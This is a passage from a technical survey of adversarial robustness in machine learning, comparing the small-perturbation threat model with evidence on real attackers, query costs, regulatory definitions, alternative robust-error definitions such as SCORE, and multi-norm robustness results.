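With malware, the attacker edits a program, but the detector works on features computed from it, such as which system functions it calls. Some defences assume that the attacker can change only a few features. This leaves out most of what malware authors do. They can rewrite the code, encrypt the payload or start with another program, provided that the result still does its job. The assumption also allows combinations of features that no working program has. An attacker who calculates a harmful set of features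 still has to build a program that has them, so a defender who trains against every allowed combination may be giving up accuracy to resist inputs that can't exist. The same difficulty arises in network intrusion detection, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) lists tight correlations between features among the reasons gradient attacks are impractical.

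Pirated video fits the perturbation ball better, because the pirate, like anyone who uploads a file, controls every pixel. But the ball is still far too small. Viewers want to see the match and will put up with cropping, a thick border or a recording filmed off a television screen, and pirates have used all three. Under the standard rules, the pirate also has complete knowledge of the detector, but video platforms do not publish their detectors.

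### A robust model against other attackers

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether resistance to small changes carries over to a less restricted attacker. They took the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. Their attacker had to keep the digit legible but could change any pixel more than two steps from a stroke. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which used no information about the model, drew a line across the digit at random and typically found an error within six tries. These failures don't contradict the original result, which did not claim robustness to such changes. They count against the hope that a solution to the toy problem of small perturbations would generalise, though the test covered only one defence on a very simple dataset.

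An even simpler attacker submits unaltered inputs and waits for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this attack easier. On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained for robustness misclassified 12.7% of unaltered photographs, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary network. Someone who submits 20 random photographs therefore has a 93% chance of getting at least one error from the robust network and a 63% chance from the ordinary one.

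Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what to conclude from this, and the paper includes his dissent. In his view, the total amount of input space on which a model errs matters little for security. What matters is whether an attacker can find the errors easily and repeat them. He proposed weighing clean accuracy against accuracy under attack by how often the model will meet an attacker. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers, the expected accuracy is

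$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{attack}}$$

If the ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets nothing right under attack, the robust one, which kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD, is the better choice once $q$ exceeds about 15%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison in which one defence became worthwhile at 7.1%, while a model trained against PGD was never the best choice at any share. These thresholds depend on the attack used, since a stronger attack lowers $A_{\text{attack}}$ and raises the threshold. They also assume that attackers stay in the ball and that all errors are equally bad, but for a spam filter, losing an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through.

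### How attackers behave

The best-known evidence on real attackers comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration between academics and practitioners at firms including Meta and Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Because a public database includes only what someone noticed and reported, they then turned to a security company's records.

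The company ran a commercial detector that used image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages out of hundreds of thousands. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples in the broad sense. The makers of these pages had used simple tricks, often several at once, that did not require computing gradients. They had restyled the imitated company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades.

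Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out the use of gradients, because they can't tell from a finished page how it was made. They also saw only pages that had left the detector uncertain, so they would have missed any attack good enough to make it confidently wrong. The study is good evidence that simple methods work and that criminals use them, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything better.

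Their account of Facebook's defences against spam explains why attackers might not bother. A post passes through four layers. The first three look for signs that a script is acting, check whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and check whether it behaves like an ordinary user's. Only the last layer classifies the content, and researchers usually attack that one. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible and may get different responses to the same post. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise object that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is part of a longer pipeline.

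Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the same conclusion, but little of it comes from observing attackers directly. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, collected messages that employees of five companies had reported over ten months. Every message had passed all the security layers in place, so criminals do evade whole systems. The sample can't show how often, because it contains only messages that a recipient recognised as phishing.

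*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on a deployed detector that uses gradients to choose promising changes and then tries out candidates. Trying more candidates at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already picked out the important changes. The researchers accept that a real attacker might not use gradients, but assume that such an attacker would follow much the same procedure with random guesses. If so, not knowing the model makes an attack slower but does not otherwise change it. *A No-Defense Defense* goes further for intrusion detectors, arguing that outsiders can neither see the gradients nor query the system. Their most practical attack is therefore a change made without feedback, and defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit for the resources they take. The paper bases this argument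 on how such systems work and relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for how attackers behave.

### What an attack costs

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained in 2022 why adversarial examples were not a priority there. In remarks that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, he said that the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious mark in common, not finding the right change to the input. He added that plenty of cheaper attacks already got past detection.

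Researchers usually measure cost by counting queries, the inputs that an attacker submits in order to see the model's answers. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this count misses the main expense. A platform that filters banned pictures hardly notices one more holiday photograph, but a picture it flags may cost the uploader their account. They therefore propose the measure

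$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts those that the model labels as bad, $c_0$ is the small cost of any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of being flagged.

In tests on ImageNet, every existing attack had at least half of its queries assigned to the category the attacker was trying to escape. The most query-efficient attack, RayS, typically needed 328 queries to get within the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, and 244 of them would have been flagged. If a flag counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query, flags make up more than 99.8% of the weighted total.

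Many flagged queries come from measuring how far a picture must change before the model's answer flips. Attacks measure this by repeatedly halving the interval, which puts many of the trials on the flagged side. Debenedetti and colleagues instead approach the boundary from the safe side in smaller steps, so that a search can end at its first flag. Their versions cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 but needed more unflagged ones. Their version of RayS needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. Their stealthiest L2 attack needed 350 to 1,400 times as many, which is worthwhile only if a flag is roughly 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query.

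Even these attacks may be too easy to detect. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. But attack methods are still improving. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) designed searches that minimise a weighted total of queries, in which some queries count more than others, whereas earlier stealthy attacks focused on avoiding flags.

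Neither kind of query count includes human labour. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page and detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The two-person team that used the fewest queries made its last submission on the final day of the 42-day contest, partly because it had waited to see how its rivals did. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The team that used 9,982 queries had probably automated the work and may have spent the least effort.

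In work presented in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that only three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted labour. They want threat models to include both, and they see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. By contrast, researchers usually consider a defence broken if an informed attacker can defeat it.

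### How official texts state the target

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference taxonomy of these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). For models that classify or predict, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they happen. A separate part covers generative AI, including language models and agents. Attackers may aim to cause wrong answers, make a service unavailable or extract private data, and their capabilities may include control of the training data or the source code. The security position frames the problem this way, and a perturbation ball could not describe much of it.

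The taxonomy's treatment of evasion is closer to the small-perturbation view. Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial examples as inputs that change the model's prediction while remaining similar to an original, for instance by some distance measure. They call attacks without inside knowledge the most practical, and justify studying fully informed attackers mainly as a test of the worst case. They set no acceptable level of risk, because it depends on the application, and following NIST's guidance is voluntary.

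Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This is almost exactly the broad definition of an adversarial example, with no mention of distance or a starting input. The Article requires measures that suit the circumstances and risks, but sets no norm, budget or minimum score. A certificate of robustness within a small ball around an input could support a provider's case, but it would not show that the system resists the attacks it is likely to face.

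Article 15 does not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law regulates.

### Replies from defenders of the ball

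One reply is that realistic threat models are specific to one system. Results about two platforms' spam filters are hard to compare, and outsiders can rarely test either filter. Only a fifth of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed had experimented on a real system. The perturbation ball gives everyone the same precisely defined problem, and Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules had helped the field to grow. This is a good reason to keep a shared benchmark, but not to treat its score as a measure of security. Comparison also does not always require identical threats. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can work out the cost of an attack at their own prices.

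Another reply is that attackers change their methods, so a defence built around today's tricks will soon be out of date. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter built to catch deliberate misspellings, a common trick at the time, but note that years later nobody had a perfect filter. The costs that deter attackers change too. Berlin's explanation dates from 2022, and coding agents can now do much of the engineering he described as the expensive part. Old records without gradient attacks are therefore a poor guide to whether attackers will use them in the next few years.

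Attackers may invent new methods, so defending only against attacks already on record is not enough. This is a reason to consider the worst an attacker could do within a realistic set of actions. It is not a reason to prefer invariance to small perturbations, which excludes most existing attacks and is no better at anticipating new ones. To prepare for new attacks, a defender can leave some kinds of input change out of training and test on those, as benchmarks of unforeseen attacks do.

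The last reply repeats the minimum-requirement argument that a defence which fails an easy abstract test will fail harder ones. This assumes the attacker can make every change in the ball, which the pirate largely can but the malware author can't. Limited knowledge also weakens the argument, because an attacker who loses their account after being flagged a few times may never find an error in the ball, even if one exists.

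Even where the reply holds, it shows only that failing in the ball can disqualify a defence. A defence that passes may still be inadequate, as the repainted digits showed, and the better of two defences in the ball may not be the better one against a wider attack. Failure is also a matter of degree, since every classifier with a non-zero error rate fails the test set attack some of the time. A defender choosing between two imperfect models needs to know how often each will fail against its likely attackers, and how much those attackers will have to spend.

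## Correct answers throughout the neighbourhood as the target

Researchers can keep the perturbation ball, with its exact limits, and still score the model against the true label of each changed input inside it, as the security view does. Under this target, if a small change turns a handwritten 7 into a 1, the model should answer "1".

### Three definitions of error

In 2018 researchers were already using several definitions of an error under attack, often without noticing that they differed. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted them by what they compare with the model's answer on the changed input. Let $B(x)$ be the ball around an ordinary input $x$, and let $F$ and $F^*$ again be the model's answer and the true label. Each risk is the probability that the ball contains some point $x'$ that counts as an error:

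$$\begin{aligned}
\text{prediction change:}\quad & \Pr[\exists x' \in B(x):\ F(x') \neq F(x)] \\
\text{constant-in-the-ball:}\quad & \Pr[\exists x' \in B(x):\ F(x') \neq F^*(x)] \\
\text{exact-in-the-ball:}\quad & \Pr[\exists x' \in B(x):\ F(x') \neq F^*(x')]
\end{aligned}$$

Prediction-change risk does not depend on the true labels and matches local robustness as Mangal and colleagues define it. Constant-in-the-ball risk is the usual robust error. The names "constant-in-the-ball" and "exact-in-the-ball" come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019). Diochnos and colleagues call these "corrupted instance" and "error region" risk, respectively.

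All three agree if the model is right on every ordinary input and no permitted change alters the true label. Otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label is "0" below 0.5 and "1" above it, and an attacker can change an input by up to 0.1.

| Classifier | Error on unaltered inputs | Prediction change | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball |
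|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (switches at 0.5) | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Switches at 0.4 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Always answers "1" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 60% |

An attacker can push any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the point where the perfect classifier changes its answer. The first two definitions count these inputs as errors, although the classifier's new answer is correct. A classifier that always answers "1" has no prediction-change risk, because its answer never changes. But it is wrong on the lower half of the inputs, and the exact definition also counts inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 as errors, because an attacker can move them into the half where "1" is wrong.

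The middle row poses the biggest problem for the usual definition. A classifier that switches at 0.4 mislabels a tenth of ordinary inputs, yet it has the same constant-in-the-ball risk as the perfect classifier, as does any classifier with a single switch between 0.4 and 0.6. The example depends on having data right up to the switch. If no inputs fell between 0.4 and 0.6, the perfect classifier would have zero risk under all three definitions.

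The usual definition can also make a model look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied monotone conjunctions, rules that output "yes" only if every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits and a learner's rule lists those 5 and 45 others. On random inputs the learner's rule almost always outputs "no", and an attacker needs about 25 changes on average to make it output "yes". But the attacker can also set the 5 relevant bits to 1, which usually takes two or three changes. The correct output is then "yes", but the model still outputs "no". The prediction-change definition does not count this error, which is an example of excessive invariance. The constant-in-the-ball definition overstates robustness in much the same way. One standard learning algorithm produces such overlong rules for many targets.

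Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact definition because the true rule always has zero risk under it. Their extreme example is a parity rule, whose answer depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the right answer, so the true rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100% even when the adversary can flip only one bit.

### Counting only changes that keep the true label

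A smaller repair is to forbid the attacker from changing the true label. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, define the label by a reference classifier, such as human vision, and count a change as adversarial only if the reference gives the same answer before and after it. Writing $F^*$ for the reference and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, their corrected adversarial risk is

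$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon \\ F^*(x+\delta)=F^*(x)}} \mathbb{1}[F(x+\delta)\neq F^*(x)] - \mathbb{1}[F(x)\neq F^*(x)]\Big]$$

The subtraction removes the model's ordinary errors, which are inputs it gets wrong without any attack. In the example on the line, the perfect classifier's corrected risk is zero, and the classifier that switches at 0.4 has a corrected risk of 10%, from inputs between 0.3 and 0.4. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is 30% because it also includes the ordinary errors and the inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. An attacker can move inputs in that last range to where the true label is "0" and the model still answers "1". The corrected risk leaves them out because the true label has changed. The corrected risk therefore measures only excessive sensitivity, while the exact-in-the-ball risk also covers excessive invariance.

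Suggala and colleagues use the correction to argue that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle. They consider training a classifier to minimise ordinary error plus $\lambda$ times the corrected risk, where $\lambda$ is the weight on robustness. If the reference is as accurate as any classifier can be, every solution has the best possible ordinary accuracy, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The same holds for the uncorrected risk only under a margin condition, which requires that ordinary inputs have zero probability of lying within $\epsilon$ of a point where the reference gives a different answer. If the reference is less than optimal, as tired or careless human labellers might be, accuracy and robustness conflict again, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them.

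The theorem assumes that the classifier can be any function and that the data distribution is fully known. It shows that a definition need not create a conflict, but does not establish whether real networks trained on limited data will face one.

### SCORE and the paradox of the usual robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, made a similar argument about probabilities. Networks do not just pick a label but give each one a probability, and the truth can be uncertain too, since people may disagree about a blurry photograph. Let $P(x)$ be the true label probabilities at $x$, let $Q(x)$ be the model's, and let $D$ measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual robust error is then

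$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} D\big(P(x),\, Q(x')\big)\Big]$$

Paradoxically, a model that reports the true probabilities does not generally minimise this measure. Suppose two equally common images lie in each other's balls, and the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. Let $D$ be the difference in the probability of "cat". A model that reports the truth has an error of 0.3, because its answer for each image differs by that much from the true probability for the other. A model that reports 0.75 for both images has an error of 0.15, the lowest possible. Training on this measure therefore rewards the model for giving both images the same probability, even though their true probabilities differ.

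The revised formula compares the model with the truth at the changed input:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} D\big(P(x'),\, Q(x')\big)\Big]$$

Pang and colleagues call this the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. Under SCORE, the truthful model has an error of zero and the blurred one still has 0.15. They trained one network on the usual error and another on SCORE, using 60,000 samples from a one-dimensional problem whose true probabilities they knew. The network trained on the usual error did not converge to those probabilities, while the one trained on SCORE came close.

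For photographs nobody has a formula for $P(x')$. Training on SCORE directly would require knowing how the true probabilities change as the pixels change, and when Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with generative methods, the estimates were too noisy to use. They looked for bounds instead. Define the constant

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} D\big(P(x),\, P(x')\big)\Big]$$

which measures how much the true probabilities vary within a ball and does not depend on the model. If $D$ is a proper distance, so that going from one point to another via a third is never shorter than going directly, then

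$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\leq\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\leq\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

The upper bound follows from applying the triangle inequality to $P(x')$, $P(x)$ and $Q(x')$. The distance from $P(x')$ to $P(x)$ is at most $C$ on average, and the distance from $P(x)$ to $Q(x')$ is at most the usual error. The same argument with the points in a different order gives the lower bound.

The upper bound justifies ordinary adversarial training up to a point, since reducing the usual error also lowers the upper bound on SCORE. But the lower bound shows that SCORE can reach zero only if the usual error equals $C$. Once the usual error is below $C$, the model must be smoother than the truth, and every further reduction raises the minimum value of SCORE. In the example with two images, $C$ is 0.3 and the blurred model has a usual error of 0.15, so its SCORE is at least 0.15.

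Pang and colleagues observed this turning point in another run on their one-dimensional problem, where $C$ was about 0.12. Both errors fell for roughly the first 100 training steps. Then the usual error dropped below $C$ and kept falling while SCORE began to rise. They suggest that this may explain robust overfitting, in which prolonged adversarial training reduces robust accuracy on new images, but they do not consider the explanation conclusive. The turning point also can't be used to decide when to stop training on real photographs, because $C$ is unknown there. They chose their stopping points in the usual way, by measuring accuracy under PGD on a separate set of images.

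### What the SCORE experiments found

Training usually measures the distance between probabilities with the KL divergence, which is not a true distance metric. True metrics did poorly in practice, and a small CIFAR-10 network trained with the L1 distance reached at best 47.8% accuracy under PGD. Pang and colleagues therefore proved a version of the bounds that also covers the square of a metric, and replaced the KL divergence with squared error. They tested this in standard adversarial training and in TRADES, a variant that separately penalizes changes in the model's output within the ball. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard budget of 8/255.

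| Training | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network, standard | KL | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| | Squared error | 82.8% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small network, TRADES | KL | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| | Squared error | 83.8% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10, large network, a million generated images | KL | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| | Squared error | 88.6% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100, large network, a million generated images | KL | 60.5% | 33.5% |
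| | Squared error | 64.0% | 33.7% |

Clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy did not fall, without extra computation. The large networks trained with squared error made only half as many passes through the data as the earlier models in the comparison. But part of the gain in clean accuracy probably came from a smaller TRADES penalty. In the paper's runs on a medium-sized network with squared error, reducing the penalty's weight from 6 to 4 raised clean accuracy from 86.6% to 87.9%.

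These results are only indirect evidence for the new target. In each run the model still learned from the original image's label, so only the shape of the loss changed. The bounds also do not explain why squared error should beat the KL divergence, because Pang and colleagues derive a similar bound for KL.

Pang and colleagues still test with AutoAttack. With single labels in place of probabilities, SCORE becomes exact-in-the-ball risk, and they assume that the most likely label stays the same throughout the ball. Exact and constant robustness then coincide, so AutoAttack measures both. Their objection is therefore narrower than that of Gourdeau and colleagues, because they accept that the label should stay fixed under small changes and object only to fixing the probabilities as well. They also concede that some conflict between accuracy and robustness remains when training data is limited.

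The scores were near the top of the leaderboards in 2022. In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a 2024 model, had 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. It used a larger network and 300 million synthetic images, and its ten-point lead in robust accuracy is far bigger than any gain from changing the loss. The medium-sized SCORE network ranked 22nd on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

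*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also lets a model respond to small changes. It proposes that the network's internal representation should change in proportion to the input, so that half of a perturbation produces half of the internal change, while the final label stays the same. Wang, Ye and colleagues began with an experiment on CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could flip with a tenth of the usual budget. Training on weaker perturbations of these images improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, whereas weakening the perturbations of all the other images seriously reduced it. This suggests that using a single budget for every image gives up some clean accuracy for little robustness.

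### A different radius for each point

A single radius for all inputs may be too large where classes are close together and too small where they are far apart. Even a slightly excessive radius can greatly increase robust error. If the data consist of two equally common inputs, at 0 and at 1, with different labels, a classifier that switches at 0.5 has no robust error at a radius of 0.49. At a radius of 0.51, the balls around the two inputs overlap, and the same classifier fails on both. No classifier can then exceed 50% robust accuracy, which a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere achieves. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove that a slightly excessive radius can make the most accurate and the most robust classifier disagree on half of the data, even when classes are fully separated and labels are certain.

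They propose giving each input its own ball, the largest one in which the best possible classifier keeps its answer. A model fails on an input if it mislabels the input or changes its answer anywhere in that ball. In the earlier example with a switch at 0.5, the ball around an input at 0.2 would have a radius of 0.3, the ball around an input at 0.49 would have a radius of 0.01, and the perfect classifier would make no errors.

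Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, developed a similar idea at the same time. Their ideal classifier gives the most likely label wherever data can occur, and elsewhere copies the label of the nearest such point. Each input's region contains the points that are closer to it than to anything with a different label. They prove that this classifier is as robust over these regions as it is accurate, so robustness does not reduce its accuracy. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can have larger regions around every input.

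A simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the $k$ closest training examples, approaches this ideal as the data grow if $k$ grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples while its share of them shrinks to zero. Slower growth is enough for ordinary accuracy but not for this kind of robustness, because the vote has to be right throughout a region and not just at one point. Methods that divide the space into cells can fail altogether, because a cell without data gets no meaningful label.

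Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri admit that nobody can compute their regions in practice, because the regions depend on where data can occur. They tested the theory on artificial data. Chowdhury and Urner offer a substitute that anyone can compute. Their method measures the distance from each training example to the nearest example with a different label, then draws a ball around the example with a radius of at most half that distance, so balls with different labels never overlap. Training can use random points from each ball, labelled the same as its centre. They prove that, when each input has only one possible label, this preserves the accuracy of a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example.

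On standard image datasets, an adaptive radius would do little to ensure that the true label stays the same throughout each ball. According to measurements cited by Mangal and colleagues, differently labelled images in these datasets are at least twice the usual perturbation budget apart. The adaptive balls would therefore be no smaller than the standard ones, and could still contain altered images that people would label differently. The adaptive radius uses distance as a substitute for human judgement, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014 when they copied labels from nearby points.

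### The missing labels

The main objection to exact robustness is that nobody knows the true labels of inputs outside the dataset. Measuring it would require someone to label each input the attack finds, whereas the usual robust error needs only the original input's label. Gourdeau and colleagues, who prefer the exact definition, acknowledge this as an obvious disadvantage.

The objection still affects which definition of robustness researchers use. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) say they use constant-in-the-ball robustness because they do not know the true labels of their altered samples.

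Proving that a network's answers are correct throughout the neighbourhood is even harder, because there is no formula for human judgement to compare them with. The only available method is to use the theorem of Mangal and colleagues, which combines a certificate that the network's answer is constant across the neighbourhood with a separate assumption that the true label is constant too.

Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a goal differs from measuring progress towards it. One can adopt the exact definition and use constant-in-the-ball risk as an approximation where small changes are unlikely to alter the label. This seems right, but the approximation needs checking. Researchers can check it by showing people a sample of altered images and finding out how often the label has changed.

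SCORE's bounds partly answer the objection. They let a trainer improve agreement with the truth throughout the ball without seeing labels there, and they limit the gap between the usual error and SCORE to at most $C$. But $C$ depends on the same missing information. When the truth barely changes within a ball, $C$ is small and the usual error is a good guide, but the bounds are loose when the truth changes a lot. In the two-image example, they place the blurred model's SCORE only between 0.15 and 0.45.

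### How hard each target is to learn

Missing labels also limit what any learning method can achieve. Gourdeau and colleagues consider inputs of $n$ bits and an attacker who can flip a few of them. They call a class of rules learnable if the number of examples needed grows at most polynomially in $n$ and the required precision.

Under the exact definition, they prove that even if the attacker can flip only one bit, no class of rules is learnable for every distribution of data unless it contains a single rule or two rules that disagree on every input. Suppose, for example, that the true rule is either "copy the first bit" or "copy the second bit", and that these two bits are always equal in the data. No number of examples can show which rule is true. Flipping either bit makes the rules disagree, so whatever the learner answers on the altered input is wrong under one of them. The learner's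 risk is therefore 50% or more under at least one of the two rules. Without an attacker, the learner could use either rule, since both are always correct on unaltered data.

Assumptions about the data help somewhat. If inputs are uniformly random, monotone conjunctions are learnable as long as the attacker can flip at most on the order of $\log n$ bits. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) extends this result by proving that the number of examples must grow exponentially with the attacker's budget.

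The difficulty disappears if the learner can request labels for inputs it makes up. To find a monotone conjunction, it can start with a string of 1s, set one bit at a time to 0, and check whether the label changes. The $n$ labels obtained this way determine the rule on every input. For images, the equivalent would be to have people label altered pictures during training, which is expensive but possible.

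Low error rates also matter more under the exact definition. Diochnos and colleagues prove that for uniformly random bits, whatever the true rule, if a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker can raise its risk to 50% by flipping about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ bits, or 117 out of 10,000. The figure does not carry over to photographs, which are not random bits, but it shows that a small region of errors can be close to a large share of inputs.

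The constant-in-the-ball target needs far less data. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that it takes no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever changes the attacker may make. If some rule in the class has no robust error, then a number of examples proportional to

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\beta)}{\alpha}$$

is enough to bring the robust error below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich the class of rules is. The main step in their method is to train on random subsets that keep each example with probability one half, and then take a majority vote. Earlier bounds could be exponentially larger in $d$.

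This does not contradict the negative results, because the learner can copy the original label across the ball without learning the true labels there. If every rule in the class has some robust error, the learner is guaranteed only to come close to the best rule, whose error may still be high. For example, if each rule copies one bit of the input, an attacker who can flip whichever bit a rule copies defeats every rule on every input. The best robust error in the class is then 100%, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

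The theorem is also only about the number of examples needed, not computing time. Gourdeau and colleagues show that robust learning can be computationally hard under both definitions. They start with any problem that is hard to learn, repeat each input bit many times, and append the right answer as a final bit. An ordinary learner can read the last bit. An attacker can flip that bit but cannot change enough of the copies to alter the original input, so a robust learner has to solve the hard problem.

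## Targets that cover more kinds of change

Exact-in-the-ball robustness changes the label a model must give but keeps the same ball. Other researchers keep the original label and enlarge the set of permitted changes $S$. They argue that a single norm ball excludes many changes that do not affect the true label, such as a small rotation or colour shift, and that a defence built for one ball may give no protection outside it.

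### Several norms at once

The simplest enlargement is to permit several kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined two scores for this purpose. If $R(S)$ is the usual robust error for a set of changes $S$, then for the sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$ they are

$$R_{\max} = R(S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(S_i)$$

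Under $R_{\max}$ the attacker picks, for each image, whichever kind of change works. Tramèr and Boneh consider this the more natural score for security.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that resistance to one kind of change can rule out resistance to another. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and an input has one strong feature that always equals the label. It also has 10,000 weak features, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.02 times the label. The sum of the weak features averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses only this sum is right about 98% of the time. An L-infinity attacker who moves every value by 0.04 shifts the sum by 400 and reverses it, but cannot turn the strong feature from 1 to −1. An L1 attacker has a limit on the total of all changes. With a limit of 2, this attacker can reverse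 the strong feature but can shift the sum by only 2. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier, however it combines the features, can average less than 50% error against these two attackers, which is the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The conflict was milder on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose either that attack or an L1 change of about 7.8. Tramèr and Boneh then trained a network on whichever attack did more damage to each image, and it reached 61.1% against the same choice of attacks. Without any conflict, it could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested on L1 changes alone.

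A network that resists two kinds of change separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a rotation and shift with an L-infinity change, each weakened so that together they stayed within one budget. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% for a CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds of change, and from 83.8% to 62.6% for an MNIST network.

Robustness to more kinds of change is also harder to measure. Most pixels in an MNIST image are zero, so networks trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together learned to ignore pixel values below the L-infinity budget. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so gradient-based attacks failed. The networks appeared robust until Tramèr and Boneh used gradient-free attacks, which reduced the better network's accuracy to 52.4% against all three norms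 together.

Recent tests confirm that robustness under one norm is a poor predictor of robustness under another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 30 published defences under four norms. The table shows the accuracy of four of the CIFAR-10 networks under these attacks. An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 colour values, or four whole pixels, across their full range.

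| Trained against | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| L2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| L1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| All three | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

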